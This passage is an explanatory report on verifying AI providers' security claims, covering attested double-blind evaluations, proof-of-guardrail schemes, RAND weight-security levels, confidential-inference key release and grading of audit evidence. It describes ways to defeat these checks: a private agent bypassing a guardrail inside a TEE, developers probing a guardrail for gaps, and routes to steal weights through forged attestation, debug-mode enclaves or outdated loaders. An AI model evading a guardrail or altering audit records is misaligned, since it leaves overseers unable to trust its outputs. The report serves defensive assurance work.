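### From a trial with stand-ins to a commercial model

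OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this kind of audit, tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test. A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and the data. Staff from each side approved the code, which then ran in a TEE with an Nvidia H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud.

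OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a trial that took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent nearly all the time agreeing on what to run. The paper acknowledges that the trial did not protect either side's actual confidential material, and negotiations over real secrets would probably take much longer.

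In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the tests, which used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses. In January, Brundage and colleagues wrote that such evaluations had covered only a small language model and needed large efficiency gains for frontier models. The new tests are a clear advance, although Flash-Lite is one of Google's lighter models.

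But the TEE ran in Google's own cloud. Current TEEs don't protect against an attacker with physical access, so the evaluators had to trust Google not to tamper with the machine to read their prompts. It would have been better to run the test in a data centre that neither side owned.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that screens an AI agent's inputs and answers, for example to catch dangerous content. A developer can advertise one without ever turning it on. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) place an open-source guardrail in a TEE, along with a program that controls everything entering and leaving the agent. The chip measures this public software, and the developer then loads the agent, which stays private. For each answer, the chip signs the measurement and a hash of the input and answer, so a user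 can verify that the answer passed through the advertised guardrail.

The checks caught every simulated fraud: 10 altered guardrails, 100 altered attestations and 100 altered answers. The guardrail and the agent took 25% to 38% longer inside a TEE than outside one, and producing an attestation added about a tenth of a second. The machine for the TEE cost 18.5 times as much per hour ($0.192 against $0.0104) because Amazon's TEE keeps the whole system in memory, which requires a larger machine. These prices exclude fees for the language models, which ran elsewhere.

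Jin and colleagues warn against presenting this as proof of safety. One guardrail in their experiments, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and find harmful answers it lets through. If the private agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to text instructions.

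The system doesn't keep prompts confidential either. Jin and colleagues assume the developer may see them, and their agent sent prompts to outside model services. A customer who reads that an agent "runs in a TEE" should ask whether the TEE protects the customer's data or only proves that a certain program ran.

### Match the evidence to the failure

Suppose the example provider commissions a review of its attested service in February 2027. For sub-claim (b), that the software neither stores nor forwards prompts, the customer should ask the reviewer for the reviewed release's measurement and configure its client to accept only that measurement.

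The table assumes a competent auditor with inside access and a customer whose software checks every connection. In the last column, that software also accepts only reviewed releases.

| Failure | Audit alone | Attestation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | Caught if the reviewer finds the flaw | Missed, because the flawed program has a valid measurement | Customers can refuse the flawed release once a reviewer finds the problem |
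| Swapped software | Missed if the swap happens after the auditor leaves | Caught if the customer knows the right measurement | Caught, using the measurement the reviewer published |
| Lying operator | Caught only if the auditor gets evidence the operator can't alter | Caught if the lie is about the software in the TEE | Lies about staff, buildings or other systems may still succeed |
| Physical tampering | Site inspections and records may reveal it | Missed if the attacker has stolen a signing key | Still depends mainly on inspections and records |
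| Poor staff practice | Caught if it appears in the records or sample | Missed, although staff can't normally read data inside the TEE | The auditor can concentrate on data and systems outside the TEE |
| Later change | Missed until the next audit | Changes to measured software are visible, but may be unsafe | The client refuses new software until someone has reviewed it |

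## Judge claims about the protection of model weights

A customer can refuse to send a prompt until the provider's machine has passed every check, but has no similar control over the provider's model weights. The provider makes the weights, keeps all the copies and holds the keys, so the customer's software can't test the protection and stop if the test fails.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists five settings in which a company has to protect its weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations on other organisations' premises. A thief needs only one copy, so good evidence about the machines that serve customers doesn't show whether somebody can take the weights from a research cluster.

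A theft of model weights may go unnoticed, because the thief takes a copy and the original stays in place. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A provider that says nobody has ever stolen its weights may therefore have missed a theft.

Customers also have some stake in how well a provider protects its model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the provider's restrictions or monitoring. If a customer has adapted a model to its own data and stored it with the provider, a thief could copy that model too.

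### RAND's five levels

The security levels that AI companies and their critics often cite come from RAND's report. Each level, from SL1 to SL5, describes a system that should stop a certain class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation | Outside testing that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | An accredited firm reviews the system and tries to break in |
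| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | An elite team gets the design, the code and employee credentials |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | The team must have a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Nothing new, but the earlier tests still apply |

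RAND defines SL5, the highest level, more tentatively than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its class of attacker, or most of that attacker's operations. For SL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim the system would stop most of the attacker's operations.

A company's security level means that it can "likely" stop certain attackers, but doesn't show that its defences would hold against repeated attempts. RAND's experts scored 38 ways of stealing weights, and the lowest score covers any chance of success up to 20%. RAND generally adds a countermeasure only at the first level whose attackers score above the lowest score. An attack with a 20% chance of success has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The risk at a well-defended company should be much lower, because the scores assume a victim with basic defences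 and count any useful step towards the weights as a success.

Nobody awards these levels, and RAND calls its lists of measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It warns that judging whether a real system conforms is difficult and even controversial. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A provider's claim to meet SL3 is therefore a self-report until an outside body says which measures it tested.

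RAND's current guidance keeps the levels. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, rename them WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", and add a parallel scale for the techniques and know-how behind a model. They note that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. A customer who hears "level 4" should ask whether it describes the weights or the know-how.

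### What the upper levels ask of the hardware

Once suitable hardware exists, RAND wants companies at SL4 to keep weights inside a TEE while using them. The TEE must resist physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there. The TEE must also run only audited, signed code that outputs the model's answers and nothing else.

Current chips fail the requirement on physical attacks, which their manufacturers treat as out of scope. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs also depend on a TEE in the CPU to keep the host out of their memory. Running weights on these GPUs gives a provider a useful defence against remote intruders and rogue administrators, but doesn't by itself bring the provider to SL4.

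RAND also wants SL4 companies to limit, in hardware, how much data can leave the protected systems each year. Its example is 5% of the weights' size. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, so copying the whole file would take 20 years. But a thief may not need the whole file, because a model often still works well with only 4 bits of each weight. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. For this model, that is at most 100 gigabytes, which could be copied in two years. A company that follows the advice would cut its limit to 5 gigabytes a year. This limit is unusually easy to audit, because an auditor can inspect the cables and measure the traffic.

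RAND gives two ways to store weights at SL5. A company can keep them on a completely isolated network, which data rarely leaves and only after several people approve. Or it can seal them in a device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that certificate authorities use for their most sensitive keys. The device could run and fine-tune the model, but its circuits could not output the weights. RAND expected commercial services to need such devices but knew of none that existed.

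RAND cites "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3 for the device's enclosure. That standard has only four levels, so RAND presumably meant Level 4, and no provider can be certified at Level 6. RAND also asks for formal verification of critical hardware, meaning a mathematical proof that the components meet their specification.

SL5 hardly changes the requirements for outside testing. It adds a dedicated team to search for unknown flaws, but the company can employ that team itself.

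RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Their first draft describes a network with no outside connections, where companies develop, train and internally use models. A provider that claims SL5 today for a model it sells over the internet would need to explain how it reached that level ahead of this target and how it protects the weights while serving outside customers.

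The draft also makes the company's own chief security officer or site manager the authority that accredits its facilities, so a company could satisfy that part without any outsider seeing the building.

### How to release weights only to an attested machine

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design in which the weights stay encrypted until a machine proves what software it is running. The proof is the same hardware attestation that a customer's client checks, but here a key server does the checking. It works as follows:

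1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. The key server holds the decryption key.
2. The host machine starts a TEE containing a general program that can load and run models. The program holds no secrets, so the parties can inspect it.
3. The host copies the encrypted weights into the TEE.
4. The TEE creates a temporary key pair and sends the key server an attestation that includes the public key.
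5. The key server checks the attestation, encrypts the decryption key to that public key, and sends it back.
6. The TEE decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The threat model assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host, the network and the storage. The attacker can therefore copy the encrypted file. The copy is of no immediate use, but they could keep it in case someone breaks the encryption later.

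The security of the weights now depends heavily on the key server. The cloud operator's own key service is the most convenient option, but an intruder who takes over the provider's administrator account there could find the encrypted weights, edit the rule that says who may decrypt them, and decrypt them without accessing the TEE. A key server on the provider's own hardware avoids this, but the provider then has to build it securely and check attestations correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the key server to run inside the TEE, which is awkward because some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key.

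The design introduces other risks. If the key server accepts a TEE in debug mode, an attacker can probably get the weights out. If the provider retires a flawed version of the loading program but forgets to withdraw its permission, an attacker can start the old version and exploit the flaw to read the weights. An intruder in the system that compiles the program can add code that leaks the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every release of the key and, for the riskiest models, keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

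The attacks on Intel's chips also mean that a thief with the encrypted weights, a stolen attestation key and a connection to the key server could forge the attestation in step 4 and receive the decryption key. The key server should therefore also check the chip's identifier against a list of the provider's own machines.

The design covers only inference. Training normally happens before the weights are encrypted for this system, so an attacker could still steal them from an unprotected copy left over from training or from an insecure backup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying such copies or training the model inside a TEE as well.

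### Who receives the proof

In this design, the key server acts for the model's owner, so the owner receives the proof. This is valuable when the owner runs its model on someone else's machines, for example in a foreign data centre or at a bank that wants the model on its premises. The owner no longer has to rely on the operator's claims about the software.

An outsider learns nothing from this exchange unless the provider shares the evidence. To check the exchange, they would need the attestations, the source code behind the approved measurements, and the rules for releasing the key, including who can change them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one arrangement in which anyone, including customers, can read and check the code, and another in which only the model's owner and the cloud operator can.

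Even complete attestation evidence can show only that particular machines protect their copies of the weights, not that no other copies exist. To check for other copies, an auditor has to compare the provider's list of copies with what its storage systems, backups and research clusters contain.

### What companies say and what outsiders have checked

Companies' statements about their weights are often narrower than they sound. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it had more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. This is a self-report, but a fairly specific one because it names a type of attacker. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND security levels for models with certain dangerous capabilities, but readers can't infer from a recommendation which level the company has reached.

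Contributing to a standard is even weaker evidence. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues thanked OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions, but added that being named doesn't imply endorsement of the whole document. Similarly, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper gives design principles but doesn't describe how Anthropic protects Claude.

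Amazon says it designed its Nitro machines so that its own operators cannot get into customers' systems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2023 outside review by NCC Group that verified how Amazon restricts this access. A provider that keeps its weights on Nitro machines can use the review as evidence that the weights are protected from theft by Amazon's staff. The review doesn't cover theft by the provider's own staff or copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

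Other well-known reviews do not confirm that a company's weights are safe from theft. Trail of Bits and NCC Group examined how Meta's and Google's services handle users' data, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report covered the risk that models themselves misbehave. A provider that says an outside body has confirmed its weight security should be able to name the body, the systems it tested, the attacker it simulated and the date.

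### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires companies to provide adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and for their physical infrastructure. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter sets its own security goal, which names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers. The company then describes its safeguards to the EU's AI Office and supplies any reports it has from independent security reviewers.

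Companies still write most of this evidence. The European Commission can demand documents and carry out its own evaluations, which gives companies a reason to be accurate. But a company can send a report to the AI Office without an inspector having tested its defences, and customers may see only a summary.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer, and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The law doesn't require an outside audit of weight security, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer follows its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Like the False Claims Act, it makes false self-reports riskier but doesn't require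 anyone to check reports first.

The law also leaves a gap in what developers must report, because the theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. A customer who wants to hear about a theft before it causes such harm needs a contract clause that requires the developer to disclose it.

### The objection that disclosure helps attackers

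Providers can reasonably object that publishing their defences would help thieves. Thieves could use a list of the staff who can reach the weights to choose whom to bribe. RAND recommends decoy files that raise an alarm when opened, and these are useless once a thief can identify them. At SL4, RAND tells companies to treat details of their weight security as sensitive, so a better-protected company may well publish less.

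This is a good argument against publishing the details but a poor one against an audit. RAND itself wants an outside team to see the design and the code at SL3 and above. The auditor can examine the details under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a conclusion, for example that in March, testers with an ordinary engineer's credentials failed to copy a model from the serving systems. If the testers do copy a model, the auditor can hold back the result until the company has fixed the flaw.

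An audit creates some risk because the auditor's staff and notes become targets too. The company can reduce this risk by asking the auditor to try to steal a dummy file of the same size, kept behind the same defences, instead of the real weights. The auditor's notes should stay on the company's premises.

Some facts about a provider's security are safe to publish. A thief gains little from learning, for example, which class of attacker the company prepares for, or that copying all the weights out through the permitted connections would take 20 years. If a provider won't disclose these facts or let an auditor confirm them, customers have to rely on its word.

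### A claim of SL4 from the example provider

Suppose the example provider says it protects its weights at SL4. When asked which copies this covers, it names those on the machines that serve customers. An outside team with employee credentials tested those machines in March 2027 and could not extract a dummy file.

The customer then learns that the research group keeps another copy on an ordinary cluster, where 140 engineers can read the files directly. RAND rules this out at SL3, where even authorised staff may use the weights only in ways that make copying difficult. The provider as a whole therefore falls short of SL3. The customer can accept the March test result for the serving machines but should reject the claim of SL4 until the provider has secured the research copy and an outside team has tested it.

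## Assign a rating, and why the top tier demands both kinds of evidence

An assurance level measures how much confidence the evidence about a provider's defences justifies, whereas RAND's levels measure how strong those defences are. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A provider can also have excellent security but no evidence of it except its own statements, and a customer then has to give it a low assurance rating.

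### Three schemes that grade evidence

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI has two levels. Level 1 is the self-assessment, with or without the Valid-AI-ted badge. Level 2 requires an outside audit by one of four routes: ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both together, or SOC 2. The provider must also submit a questionnaire that has passed Valid-AI-ted, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. The alliance calls the SOC 2 route "Attestation", in the accounting sense.

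The meaning of Level 2 has changed within a year. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) describes the first version, which required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire scored by Valid-AI-ted. That version did not require an outside check of the provider's answers about AI security. A provider could also answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it described the gaps and set a date for closing them.

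The alliance has since tightened the scheme. Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026), published in March, sets out how certification bodies should assess the alliance's AI Controls Matrix as part of an ISO audit. The alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026) now requires the auditor to submit the certificate for the ISO routes. A customer should therefore check the date and route of a Level 2 listing, because an early one may depend largely on answers that only software has graded.

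Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of the most advanced AI companies. At AAL-1, a small team tests one system for a few weeks and takes the company's statements largely at face value. The team can find glaring gaps in the documents but can't tell whether staff follow the documented procedures. A customer who wants to know whether engineers follow the access rule needs at least AAL-2, where auditors spend months, interview staff and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves.

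At AAL-3, auditors stay for years, may examine any system or decision, and are paid by someone other than the company. AAL-4 adds hardware attestation, logs that reveal tampering, several independently selected audit teams, and inspections at short notice. Auditors would also take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

The four levels apply to several kinds of risk, including model misuse and data theft, so a customer should check both an audit's level and which risks it covers.

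*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

| Level | Who examines | Main evidence | Hardware proof |
|---|---|---|---|
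| STAR for AI Level 1 | The provider itself | A questionnaire, which software may score | Not required |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | A certification body or accounting firm | An ISO or SOC 2 audit extended to AI controls | Not required |
| AAL-1 | One outside team, for weeks | Tests of one system, plus company statements | Not required |
| AAL-2 | Accredited evaluators, for months | Internal documents, sampled logs, interviews | Not required |
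| AAL-3 | Several accredited auditors, for years | Any system or record, with constant monitoring | Cryptographic records of computing use |
| AAL-4 | Several independently selected teams, continuously | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Required |
| Independence grade 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays | Records made inside attested software | Required, or a cryptographic equivalent |

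The schemes differ most over hardware. STAR's Level 2 requires an outside audit but no hardware proof, so a provider can reach the scheme's top level without showing any customer what software its machines run. AAL-4 and independence grade 3 require both, although for grade 3 Ghanem and Al-Bander would accept a mathematical proof of the model's computation in place of attestation once that technology matures.

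### What the independence grades measure

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and audited system share | Who could alter the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provider's own operators review their own work | Same model, tools, guardrails and hosting | Anyone, including the AI agent under audit |
| 1 | A second team with the same bosses | A different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting | The provider or its host, but not the agent |
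| 2 | A separate firm that the provider hires and pays | At most the same cloud | The provider, but only by inventing a record before logging it |
| 3 | A firm that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and the auditor gets its data separately | Only someone who breaks the chip's root of trust |

For evidence, grade 3 differs from grade 2 by protecting against the swapped program in Sokolov's example. An outside witness earns only grade 2 because it can detect later changes to a log but not entries that were false from the start.

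Shared technology matters because auditors increasingly use AI models to read records. If the auditor's model belongs to the same family as the one it is checking, the two will tend to miss the same things. Suppose n reviewers are equally good, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With ρ at 0.5, ten reviewers are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges graded text and did not carry out audits, so the figure may not transfer. A person who repeats a check by hand shares none of the model's components and gets the top grade on this question. If either side won't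 disclose which models and tools it uses, the grade can't exceed 1.

### Evidence counts by how rarely an insecure provider could produce it

The argument for requiring strong evidence rests on probability. Consider sub-claim (a), that the service decrypts prompts only in a machine that staff cannot read. A provider is "sound" if this claim is true of it and "unsound" if not. Suppose there are 1,000 providers of each kind. Before seeing any evidence, a customer should be 50% confident that a provider picked at random is sound. All the rates below are invented.

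| Evidence so far | Sound providers left | Unsound providers left | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| A statement, which 95% of sound and 90% of unsound providers make | 950 | 900 | 51% |
| Also a clean audit, which 90% of sound and 30% of unsound providers get | 855 | 270 | 76% |
| Also a valid attestation, which 95% of sound and 5% of unsound providers can show | 812 | 14 | 98% |

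The statement adds almost nothing because nearly every provider would make it. The attestation adds the most because so few unsound providers could produce one. Its strength as evidence depends on the ratio between the rates at which sound and unsound providers produce it (95 to 5, or 19), so it can be strong evidence even when few sound providers offer it. Suppose that only 20% of sound providers offered attestation, because the technology is new, and 1% of unsound providers could fake it. The ratio would be 20, and a valid attestation would still raise confidence from 76% to 98%.

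An audit's value depends just as much on the auditor. If a lax auditor passes 90% of sound providers and 85% of unsound ones, 855 sound and 765 unsound providers remain after the statement and the audit. Confidence that a remaining provider is sound is 53%, barely higher than with no evidence.

For sub-claim (a), a valid attestation would make up for that bad audit and raise confidence from 53% to about 96%. The customer still needs auditors, because the attestation is evidence only for what it covers, and it doesn't cover sub-claim (d), that staff follow the access policy. A provider whose staff break the policy can show a valid attestation as easily as one whose staff follow it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and confidence in (d) stays at 76% with the good auditor and 53% with the bad one, however good the hardware is.

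Each kind of evidence also helps make up for weaknesses in the other. TEE.fail made it easier for anyone who can open a server to forge attestations. Suppose this lets 50% of unsound providers that own their machines show a valid attestation, up from 5%. Confidence in (a) then reaches only 68% with the rubber-stamp audit, but 86% with the good one, because an auditor who inspects the site and its repair records makes it harder to get away with stealing a key. This is the best reason for AAL-4 to combine attestation with unannounced inspections.

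### When the numbers do not multiply

The table assumes that an unsound provider's chances of fooling the auditor and of forging the attestation are independent, which is often false, because a provider skilled enough to steal a chip's key may also be skilled enough to prepare a convincing set of records. In the worst case, every provider that can forge the attestation can also fool the auditor. Of the 900 unsound providers that make the statement, 5% can forge an attestation, so 45 remain instead of 14, and confidence falls from 98% to 95%.

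Two audits can overlap much more. If one good audit raises confidence from 50% to 75%, a second with the same error rates raises it to 90% if the second auditor works independently. If the second auditor reuses the first auditor's sample and tests, confidence may stay at 75%. A customer who receives a SOC 2 report and an ISO certificate should check whether the same firm did both, and whether it used the same interviews and screenshots.

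Even independent evidence can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that records the contents of public web pages so that later changes can be detected. The company excluded 82 addresses because its software might have stopped reading too early. For 74 of them, the software had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read. A hash of a truncated record is correct, and a chip could sign it, but it covers only the first part of the page.

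They therefore want each important record to state whether the reading finished, what population the record came from, and what it left out and why. Asking the same three questions would have exposed the main weakness in the example provider's SOC 2 report, the missing tool for flagged prompts.

### Rate the example provider

Ghanem and Al-Bander designed their grades for audits of AI agents, but the three questions also suit this claim. Suppose the customer assigns the rating in January 2028, and the provider rents its machines from a large cloud operator whose own audit report covers physical access to the data centre.

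| Sub-claim | Evidence | Control | Sharing | Records | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Decryption only in a machine staff cannot read | The customer's own software passed every check at each connection | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (b) Software neither stores nor forwards prompts | A firm that the provider hired reviewed the release, and the customer accepts only that release's measurement | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
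| (c) No physical tampering | The cloud operator's auditor compared door logs with camera footage, both of which the operator keeps | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (d) Staff access and incidents follow policy | For flagged prompts, only the provider's word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (e) Still true after an update | The customer refuses each new release until the outside firm has reviewed it | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The claim as a whole gets 0, even though the provider has an attested service and a published code review. The customer asked whether any employee can read its prompts. Employees can do so through the tool for flagged prompts, which nobody outside the company has examined.

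The provider could raise the total to 1 fairly cheaply. Its accounting firm would have to examine the tool and the incident procedure, and draw its own sample of access records. For the total to reach 2, both the provider and the cloud operator would have to send their access records to a log that an outside party witnesses. The provider's hardware is already at grade 3, so spending more on it would not change the total.

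The customer can also narrow the claim. If the contract allows it to opt out of human review of flagged prompts, and the reviewed code enforces the opt-out, the tool no longer matters for this customer. Sub-claim (d) would then depend on the accounting firm's work. The provider's security manager chose that firm's sample of sessions from records the provider controls, so the grade would be 1 at best.

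*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes four ratings for each stage of a system's life, and the lowest of these becomes the overall rating. The bottom rating is for systems that the assessor lacked enough access to evaluate. Systems that the assessor could examine but that fell short of basic industry expectations rank one step higher. This ordering gives companies a reason to let assessors in, because refusing access earns a lower rating than a poor result does.

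### The lowest grade or the average

The example provider's five grades average 1.6, which rounds to 2. Averaging would let strong hardware compensate for unexamined staff access, but an employee who wants to read prompts will use the easiest route, and the hardware on the other routes won't stop him.

Probabilities make the same point more exactly. Suppose the customer is 98% confident in (a), 95% in (b), 90% in (c), 53% in (d) and 95% in (e). These numbers average 86%. The whole claim is true only if all five parts are true, so confidence in it can't exceed 53%, the figure for the weakest part. If the parts fail independently, it is

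0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.53 × 0.95 ≈ 0.42, or 42%.

Replacing the rubber-stamp auditor with a good one would raise (d) to 76% and the total to about 60%. Raising (a) from 98% to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point to the total.

The lowest-grade rule can be too generous when several parts are slightly weak, because the lowest grade is only an upper limit on how good the whole can be. If the customer is 90% confident in each of the five parts and they fail independently, the lowest figure is 90%, but by the same arithmetic the chance that all five hold is only 59%.

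Ghanem and Al-Bander tested their own rule with a mathematical model of an AI agent that handles purchasing. They calculated how likely an audit with each of the 64 possible combinations of grades was to find and report each of four kinds of fault, such as an operator rewriting the log. They then compared each of several ways of combining the grades against the audit's performance on the fault it handled worst, since an attacker would choose that one.

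| Rule | Combinations it overrated | Combinations it underrated |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Average | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| Product of the grades | 15.6% | 34.4% |

Averaging the grades works badly here. For example, an auditor who is appointed by a regulator and uses entirely separate technology, but reads logs that the provider could have rewritten, gets grades of 3, 3 and 1. In the model, this auditor catches most faults that leave a trace in those logs and none that don't, so an attacker who picks one that leaves no trace is certain to succeed.

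The results also weaken the case for using the lowest grade as the overall grade. The lowest grade ranked the combinations hardly better than the average did (a correlation of 0.69 with worst-case performance, against 0.68) and slightly worse than the product (0.71). An internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 caught 51.6% of cases of the fault it handled worst. An outside firm with three 2s caught 45.8%, although its overall grade is higher. Combinations with an overall grade of 1 caught between 0% and 51.6%.

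The model's inputs are assumptions, so none of these percentages describes a real audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and no longer claim that avoiding overrating is enough to justify their rule. They keep it because an adversary can attack the weakest point and because the result is easy to read. Their scales also have a problem that no simulation can fix, which is that a 2 for the auditor's independence may not be worth the same as a 2 for the records. Splitting one level in two would also change some overall grades, even if the audits stayed the same.

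The lowest grade is therefore most useful as a warning. A customer should record the grade for every sub-claim, use the lowest one to decide whether to send sensitive data, and use the full set of grades to decide what evidence to ask for next.

### What it costs and who can reach the top

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Most purchases don't justify such sums. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They intend AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

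A customer can estimate what better evidence is worth to it. Suppose a leak of its prompts would cost a hospital $20 million, and an unsound provider has a 5% chance of such a leak each year. Choosing a provider in which the hospital can be 98% confident over one that merits 76% reduces its expected loss by

0.22 × 0.05 × $20 million = $220,000 a year.

This would justify paying noticeably more for the service, though not the full cost of a private AAL-2 audit. A provider can spread the cost of one audit over all its customers.

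Spreading an audit's cost across customers favours large providers. A $300,000 audit costs $3 per customer for a provider with 100,000 business customers and $6,000 for one with 50. Critics of compulsory audits worry about this effect. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that a paper Bogen co-wrote for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from smaller rivals.

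This objection is stronger against audits than against hardware proof. A small company can rent attested machines and publish its code, and several firms that already sell attested inference are small. A narrow audit may also cost a small company much less than the estimates for leading AI companies, because the auditor has fewer staff, products and data stores to examine.

Customers can also avoid treating missing evidence as proof of bad security. If 80% of sound providers and 99% of unsound ones have no attestation, its absence lowers confidence that a provider is sound only from 76% to 72%. The small provider should still get the lower grade, because the grade describes the evidence. But the customer has little reason to assume the provider is insecure, and may reasonably use it for less sensitive data.

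Feasibility is a more serious problem for the top tier. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 by mid-year, if companies invested in standard methods and in protecting their secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

Independently appointed auditors are also rare. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they select. Ghanem and Al-Bander agree that auditors who would earn grade 3 for control "barely exist". Each of the six companies in the White House accord is hiring its own auditor, so those audits can get at most grade 2 for control.

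No whole company can therefore expect a top rating today, though a single product can come close. For sub-claim (a), a provider can already offer a fresh attestation that customers check themselves and an outside review of the same software. An empty top tier still has some use, because it stops providers from presenting the best evidence now available as the best possible.

### Claims that hardware cannot support

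Hardware evidence should be compulsory only for the parts of a claim that depend on what software a machine runs, so it would make no sense to demand an attestation for how managers handle incidents. For sub-claim (d), hardware can at most protect the records. If the system that approves access requests runs inside a TEE and signs its log, an auditor can be more confident that nobody invented the approvals. The auditor still has to find out whether managers read the requests before approving them.

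Attestation can make a bad process look rigorous. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers a funding body that uses an attested model to score research proposals. Applicants could verify that the approved model and scoring rules produced their scores. But if the rules favour a certain style of proposal, the attestation proves only that the funding body applied flawed rules consistently. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the result of a badly designed audit with excellent evidence "well-attested irrelevance".

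The customer can guard against this by splitting the claim into parts before looking at any evidence. If a provider offers the same attestation for all five parts of the example claim, at least one part is unsupported.

### Whether ratings create false confidence

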